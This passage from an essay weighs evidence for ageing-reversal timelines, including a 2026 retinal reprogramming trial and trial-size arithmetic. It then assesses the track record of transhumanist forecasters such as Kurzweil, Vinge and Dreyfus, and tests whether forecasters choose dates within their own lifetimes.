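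Olshansky accepts much of this reply. In *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?* (2017), he argued for targeting ageing itself instead of one disease at a time. He still calls escape velocity "voodoo demography" because he doubts that medicine could sustain such a pace. The reply is right that past trends can't rule out a new kind of therapy. But because those trends also can't show when one will arrive, the case for the 2030s has to rest on evidence about the therapies themselves.

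### What the human trials show

In *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, Steele (2026) asks whether medical progress, perhaps sped up by AI, could arrive in time for people now middle-aged. The Greek news site Newsbomb's *Μπορεί οι σημερινοί κάτω των 50 να ζήσουν πολύ περισσότερο* (2026) answers that no therapy has yet stopped human ageing and that the cutoff of 50 has no scientific basis.

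The most ambitious trial uses partial cellular reprogramming, which switches on genes that make old cells behave like young ones without turning them back into stem cells. Ledford (2026) reports in *World-first* that the Boston company Life Biosciences announced its first patient on 9 June 2026. A virus carries three genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye, and the genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic. In 2020, the same genes restored some vision in old mice and in mice with glaucoma.

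The company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma and later some with another disease of the optic nerve. The trial is mainly a test of safety, because reprogramming could make cells cancerous, and the eye is a relatively safe place to test for that risk. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that the company was not yet looking at rejuvenating the whole body. A good result would therefore show that doctors can treat one tissue this way, which is much less than de Grey expects of his first generation of therapies.

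Evidence for simpler treatments is also weak. Newsbomb reports that neither metformin, a diabetes drug, nor rapamycin, which suppresses the immune system, has been shown to lengthen the lives of healthy people. In the CALERIE trial, volunteers ate less for two years. One DNA-based marker suggested that they aged 2–3% more slowly, but two other markers showed no significant improvement. Even if the first marker is accurate and the effect lasted from age 30 to 80, it would reduce ageing by only 12 to 18 months.

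The stronger a therapy is, the sooner researchers can prove that it works. According to the US life table, a man of 60 has about a 1.2% chance of dying within a year. By the standard formula for planning trials, a five-year trial with about 1,200 such men would have an 80% chance of detecting a therapy that halved their death rate. The trial would need about 60,000 men to detect a therapy that lowered the rate by 8.3%, the improvement that escape velocity requires each year. Researchers could therefore recognise a dramatic breakthrough fairly quickly, but would struggle to confirm the small improvements that are supposed to follow. They would also have to wait decades to find out whether the benefit lasts.

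Hardly anyone is running trials of this kind. Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* (2024), although written by a supporter, warns that at the current pace a few more decades could pass without good data on how even the early therapies affect lifespan.

### Faster discovery and slow trials

Kurzweil expects AI to remove this delay. He told his interviewer that computers would generate millions of possible treatments for every problem and test them all, and that by 2030 researchers would run trials on "simulated humans". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz similarly says in FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan* that detailed models of individual patients could cut trials from years to months or even weeks. But according to the same page, AI's explanations can be wrong and laboratories still have to check them.

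Researchers can test a simulation of a known disease against past trials. No past trial shows how much longer people lived after a therapy against ageing, so the first simulations of such a therapy would have little to be tested against. A blood test that reliably predicted lifespan could also shorten trials, but the three markers in CALERIE gave conflicting results.

Without such a shortcut, trials would still limit how fast medicine improves, however quickly AI found new therapies. Computing improves much faster partly because engineers can measure a new chip's speed within minutes and start on the next one. One medical tool, DNA sequencing, has already improved at that pace, but life expectancy did not rise any faster as a result.

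Slow trials are a much bigger problem for Kurzweil's date than for de Grey's mechanism. If each generation of therapies gave people 20 or 30 healthy years, researchers could spend ten years testing the next one and still have it ready in time. But for people to reach escape velocity by 2032, therapies for the whole body would already have to be in large human trials. The reprogramming trial covers only the eyes of about 18 people. Its planned follow-up is five years, according to The News International's *Can aging be reversed?*, so it won't finish before mid-2031.

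## How well the forecasters have done, and whether hope sets their dates

For decades, transhumanists have predicted the years when radical technologies would arrive, and many of those years have passed. The old forecasts show which kinds of prediction tend to come true and how far to trust a forecaster's predictions for years still to come. They also provide a way to test whether people choose dates they hope to live to see.

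### How to score a forecast

Anyone scoring a list of predictions has to split the text into separate statements, decide what each one means, choose how late it can come true and still count, and find out whether it did. The scorer can be generous or harsh at each step.

Some predictions are too vague to grade. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a certain issue would be complicated because a growing part of most jobs consists of learning new skills. In the discussion around *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a call for volunteers by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, someone asked if this was about telling whether employees are working or shirking. Two honest raters could easily give the prediction opposite grades.

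A forecaster's score also depends on how the text is split into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who commented on Armstrong's post *Assessing Kurzweil* had marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives the forecast a score of 50% even though it got the interesting part wrong. Another commenter pointed out that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer speed in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would succeed or fail together. A long list of predictions drawn from one trend may therefore provide little more evidence than a single prediction.

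Critics and admirers can also pick the examples that suit them. Kurzweil complains, with some justification, that one commentator listed three of his accurate predictions and five supposedly false ones, and left out almost all the rest.

If a forecaster gives probabilities, scorers can take confidence into account. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" by 2000. If that meant 51%, he scores 0.26, barely worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50%. If he had said 95%, he would have scored 0.90. Kurzweil gave no probabilities for most of his 2009 and 2019 predictions, so scorers can only count how many came true,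 and that count means little unless we also know how hard the predictions were.

### Kurzweil's score for himself

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He found 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. The programmer Dan Luu notes that people often repeat this figure, and quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who calls it "stunning". Diamandis describes the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil has made since the 1990s, although they all come from one book and concern one year.

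Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within the next year or couple of years. He defends this by saying that the book made its predictions by decade, and that his critics had thought him wrong by decades or centuries. But 12 of the 127 predictions he counted as successes had not yet come true, so his score for past forecasts depended partly on new ones. Without those 12, his score falls to 78%.

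IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports different numbers from an earlier count, in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the same book and graded 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, a combined 94%.

He also read many of his predictions generously:

- He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, counting music players in pockets and computers in hearing aids.
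- He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. He marked this correct too, because cameras and music players are computers without keyboards.
- He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct, counting the printer on a desk and expecting processors with several cores to make up the number.

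Kurzweil reasonably objects to judging a 1990s text by later marketing categories, but a reader in 1999 would hardly have taken his prediction about jewellery to mean a music player in a shirt pocket.

### What independent raters found

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes a more independent test. The researchers split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. They stressed that a prediction had to be useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, not just impressive in hindsight. The volunteers graded each statement on a five-point scale and accepted anything true by 2011.

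In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise, with 34 volunteers assessing 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages for the 2019 statements.

| Grade | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

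The volunteers thus gave Kurzweil 42% for 2009, about half of what he gave himself, and 24% for 2019.

The figure for 2009 is fairly rough. The nine volunteers made 531 assessments, or about three per statement, and one volunteer made almost a third of them. But giving each volunteer equal weight changed the result by only about a percentage point. A separate group on the website Youtopia was harsher. Its ratings were 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false, but it did not grade the statements in random order. One commenter suggested that some raters may not have known about products that already existed, which would make the scores too low. The result for 2019 is firmer because it rests on about 29 assessments per statement.

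Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% a good score because many of the predictions were quite specific. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that people would pool unused computing capacity on the internet to form virtual supercomputers as powerful as a human brain. Statements picked at random would score far lower, but there is no proper baseline because nobody asked other informed people in 1999 to make or judge the same predictions.

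Armstrong and colleagues were much less impressed by how Kurzweil graded his own forecasts. They concluded that he makes poor use of feedback, and that readers should trust his model of computing trends more than his personal judgement. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle his most important dates, because those also depend on his judgement of what a given amount of computing will make possible.

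### One right, one late and one wrong

When desktops still dominated, Kurzweil correctly predicted that people would mainly use portable computers by 2009. In the third quarter of 2008, manufacturers sold 38.6 million laptops and 38.5 million desktops, the first time laptops had outsold desktops worldwide. Sales are not the same as use, since many people still had older desktops, but laptops soon pulled well ahead. Counting smartphones as portable computers strengthens the case further.

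Kurzweil also predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When he graded himself in 2010, the fastest machine was almost eight times too slow. A critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years, because IBM was already building a machine of that speed. Both descriptions fit, because a factor of eight is a large miss but only three doublings, and the speed of the fastest supercomputer had been doubling roughly every 14 months. A machine first exceeded the predicted speed on the standard test in 2013, four years late.

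His prediction that an "all-enveloping tactile environment" would be widely available and fully convincing by 2019 was wrong. It required equipment that could imitate touch all over the body, which faster chips don't provide. All the volunteers who graded the prediction called it false. They were unanimous on only four other statements, also about virtual reality or lifelike remote presence, and judged those false too.

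The statements they considered most accurate were that an underclass would still exist, and that privacy would remain a major political issue although people used almost unbreakable encryption. The second was a good forecast for 1999, but neither required a new kind of machine.

### The effect of field and lead time

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 scored much lower than those for 2009, which suggests that he is less accurate the further ahead he looks. But the two lists also differ in content, and the later one contains many failed predictions about virtual reality. A commenter who had graded earlier predictions thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and live translation had become good enough only a few years before 2020, and the methods in use in 1999 gave little reason to expect that.

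He was sometimes wrong even about the near future. At a conference in 2005, according to Marcott in *Prediction*, he said that computers would be so small by 2010 that they would disappear. In 2010, laptops and phones were still visible and in wide use.

The two effects are easier to separate in an older list, because all its predictions had the same deadline. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a hundred innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of experts grade the predictions, and they judged fewer than half to be good and timely.

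Albright grouped the list into nine fields, and the panel's results differed greatly between them. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, and kept doing so. Cheaper equipment let more people experiment with it, which helped sustain the trend.

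The forecasts all had the same lead time, so it can't explain why they were more accurate in some fields than in others. They may have been easier in some fields, but the result fits the statistical tests of extrapolation, which found that a product's future price is fairly predictable when it has followed a long, steady trend. Molecular assemblers and rejuvenation have no comparable record of improvement on which to base a forecast.

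The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, observed that someone who projected past rates of progress forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. He suggested that electronics may have led people to exaggerate how fast the world as a whole is changing. He also noted that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but unwanted, so a forecaster can be right about what is possible and still be wrong about what people will adopt.

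Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. By their own account, they agreed with at least nine in ten of the forecasts on their list. Open Philanthropy considered whether they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance of arriving by 2100. It rejected this more charitable reading because Kahn and Wiener followed the list with 25 other possibilities that they called less likely. Even on that reading, they seem to have been overconfident.

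Forecasts made before computers were no more accurate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts in a field were no more accurate than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is a reason for caution about forecasts that start with superintelligence and predict everything it would make possible.

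### Other dates that have passed or soon will

The table shows how several other forecasts stood at the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988: a supercomputer with a brain's processing power | About 2010 | Met by 2005, on his own estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993: the technological means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed, unless "means" is read very loosely |
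| Drexler, 1994: molecular manufacturing, as a cautious planning assumption | 2014 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005: advanced nanotechnology, most likely year | 2025 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence, with surprise if outside these years | 2005 to 2030 | Undecided |
| FM-2030: people no longer age | About 2030 | Undecided, but almost certain to miss |

The only forecast that clearly succeeded was about computer hardware. This list contains only well-known forecasts, so the share that failed is not an estimate of how often transhumanists are wrong.

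Vinge's window is the hardest to judge. In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he defined the singularity as the creation of beings that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", or as people becoming such beings. The AI systems of 2026 don't meet this definition, because they do better than almost everyone at some kinds of mathematics but still fail at many office tasks that take a person a few hours. Later systems might meet it by the end of 2030. Vinge devoted the talk to the possibility that the singularity won't happen, though he still considered it plausible in the fairly near future.

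FM-2030 was born in 1930 and took his name partly because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030, but he died in 2000. He also hoped that people would no longer age by about 2030. Much less time remains to meet that date than it seems, because no therapy has been shown to stop human ageing, and a five-year trial that began in 2027 would not finish until 2032.

### Do forecasters pick dates within their own lifetimes?

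FM-2030 is an extreme example of a pattern that some critics think is common. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several of her colleagues expected to escape death by uploading their minds. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of uploading and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, recalled that the years matched in every case.

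Maes did not publish the talk or keep her data. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, revived the idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) and named it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. Kelly's law is that favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He gathered predictions of the singularity and found that half of them did, assuming that everyone would live to 100.

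This is weak support. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 100 has 60 years left, so any forecast for the next 60 years fits the law, whatever the reason for it. Maes originally made a much more specific claim, that the dates fall close to the end of the forecasters' lives.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of those 55 dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

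That is far from the near-perfect match Maes reported. A weaker tendency could still exist, since they did not calculate how many dates would fall in that range by chance. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a second test on a later version of the data. If people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives, older people should expect it sooner. The correlation between age and the predicted wait was −0.017, so age explained almost none of the variation.

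But both tests concern human-level AI, and Maes was talking about uploading. AI Impacts points out that uploading or a singularity might save people from dying, but a machine that can do a person's work would not. The law could therefore still hold for the forecasts that matter most to the people who make them. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. His age alone doesn't show that the law holds, and Maes did not keep the forecasts of uploading that could settle the question.

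Kelly also suggests that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone, so the futures they can picture tend to be ones they might live to see. This explanation does not involve the fear of death.

#### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for a different habit, that of predicting human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Together these make up 36% of the predictions, compared with the 20% expected if predictions were spread evenly over the next 50 years. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

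A forecast of about twenty years is convenient because the date is close enough to make the work seem important, yet far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering of predictions around twenty years weak evidence that forecasters prefer such dates. The clustering is a problem mainly because the predictions came from different decades. If forecasters in the 1960s and the 2000s were estimating the arrival of the same thing, the later ones should have expected a much shorter wait.

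Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI varied about as much as non-experts' did. With dates after 2100 excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala find this unsurprising, because people develop good judgement when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for a single result.

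Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 doesn't follow the pattern. It was 30 years away when he made it and three years away at the end of 2026. He has kept the date but slightly changed his definition of success. The database ends in 2012, before forecasters could extrapolate from measurements of what AI systems can do. Newer forecasts don't necessarily follow the pattern, though they may have other faults.

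### Wishful thinking and its opposite

Some critics go further and describe the singularity as a religious belief expressed in technical language. They say believers expect it to come soon and bring eternal life, so they only have to survive until then. Armstrong and Sotala mention the mocking phrase "Rapture of the Nerds". The resemblance is real and is a good reason to check the forecasts carefully.

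Forecasters' hopes don't show that their dates are wrong. An engineer who badly wants a bridge to stand can still calculate its strength correctly, and others can check the calculation. Kurzweil's wish to live forever has no effect on the price of computer chips. It could more easily influence the steps that depend on his judgement, such as his choice of a billion times the capacity of all human brains as the threshold for the singularity, or his decision to count a music player as jewellery. The charge of wishful thinking is therefore much stronger against forecasts that can't be checked than against those based on public numbers.

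Hope also can't explain every early date. AI Impacts proposes testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner, but some forecasts clearly don't fit that pattern. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, gave one of the earliest dates for superhuman AI, and in one of its two endings the AI kills nearly everyone.

Sceptics have motives of their own. A commenter on Armstrong's post described one as defensive pessimism, in which people expect little so that they avoid disappointment and don't look foolish in front of their colleagues. Sceptics also seldom have to name a year, so they are harder to prove wrong.

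Sceptics who make definite predictions can be just as wrong. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who supposedly said of the Boeing 247, an airliner for ten people, that nobody would ever build a bigger plane. Within six years, Boeing flew one for more than thirty passengers. In the forecasts that Wise studied, predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change.

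In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and correctly predicted that the field's optimism would fade and that good chess programs were still a long way off. He also understood why computers would have trouble with ambiguous language. But he suggested that computers might be close to their limits, and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent ones. Computers now beat every human at chess and translate most texts well. Like Kurzweil, Dreyfus later interpreted his old predictions in his own favour. He said he had never claimed such achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues note that this is not how the 1965 paper reads.

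Someone in 1965 would have had good reasons to ignore Dreyfus, an outsider who disagreed with the much more hopeful experts. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began, included some of the most capable people in computing. They had a detailed plan and thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions, but those problems took decades. Anyone who relied on credentials would have trusted the wrong side about the short run. Still, Dreyfus's short-run success would have been a poor reason to believe his claims about the limits of computers.

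Rodney Brooks, who reported Maes's talk, has expressed his scepticism in a fairer way. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about technology and began grading them in public every year. He gave each event a date before which it would not happen, a date by which it would, or both. For some he wrote "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 31 December 2049. He grades himself, as Kurzweil did, but the dates make it easier for others to check his grades. Even a prediction that something won't happen before 2050 can be proved wrong in any year until then.
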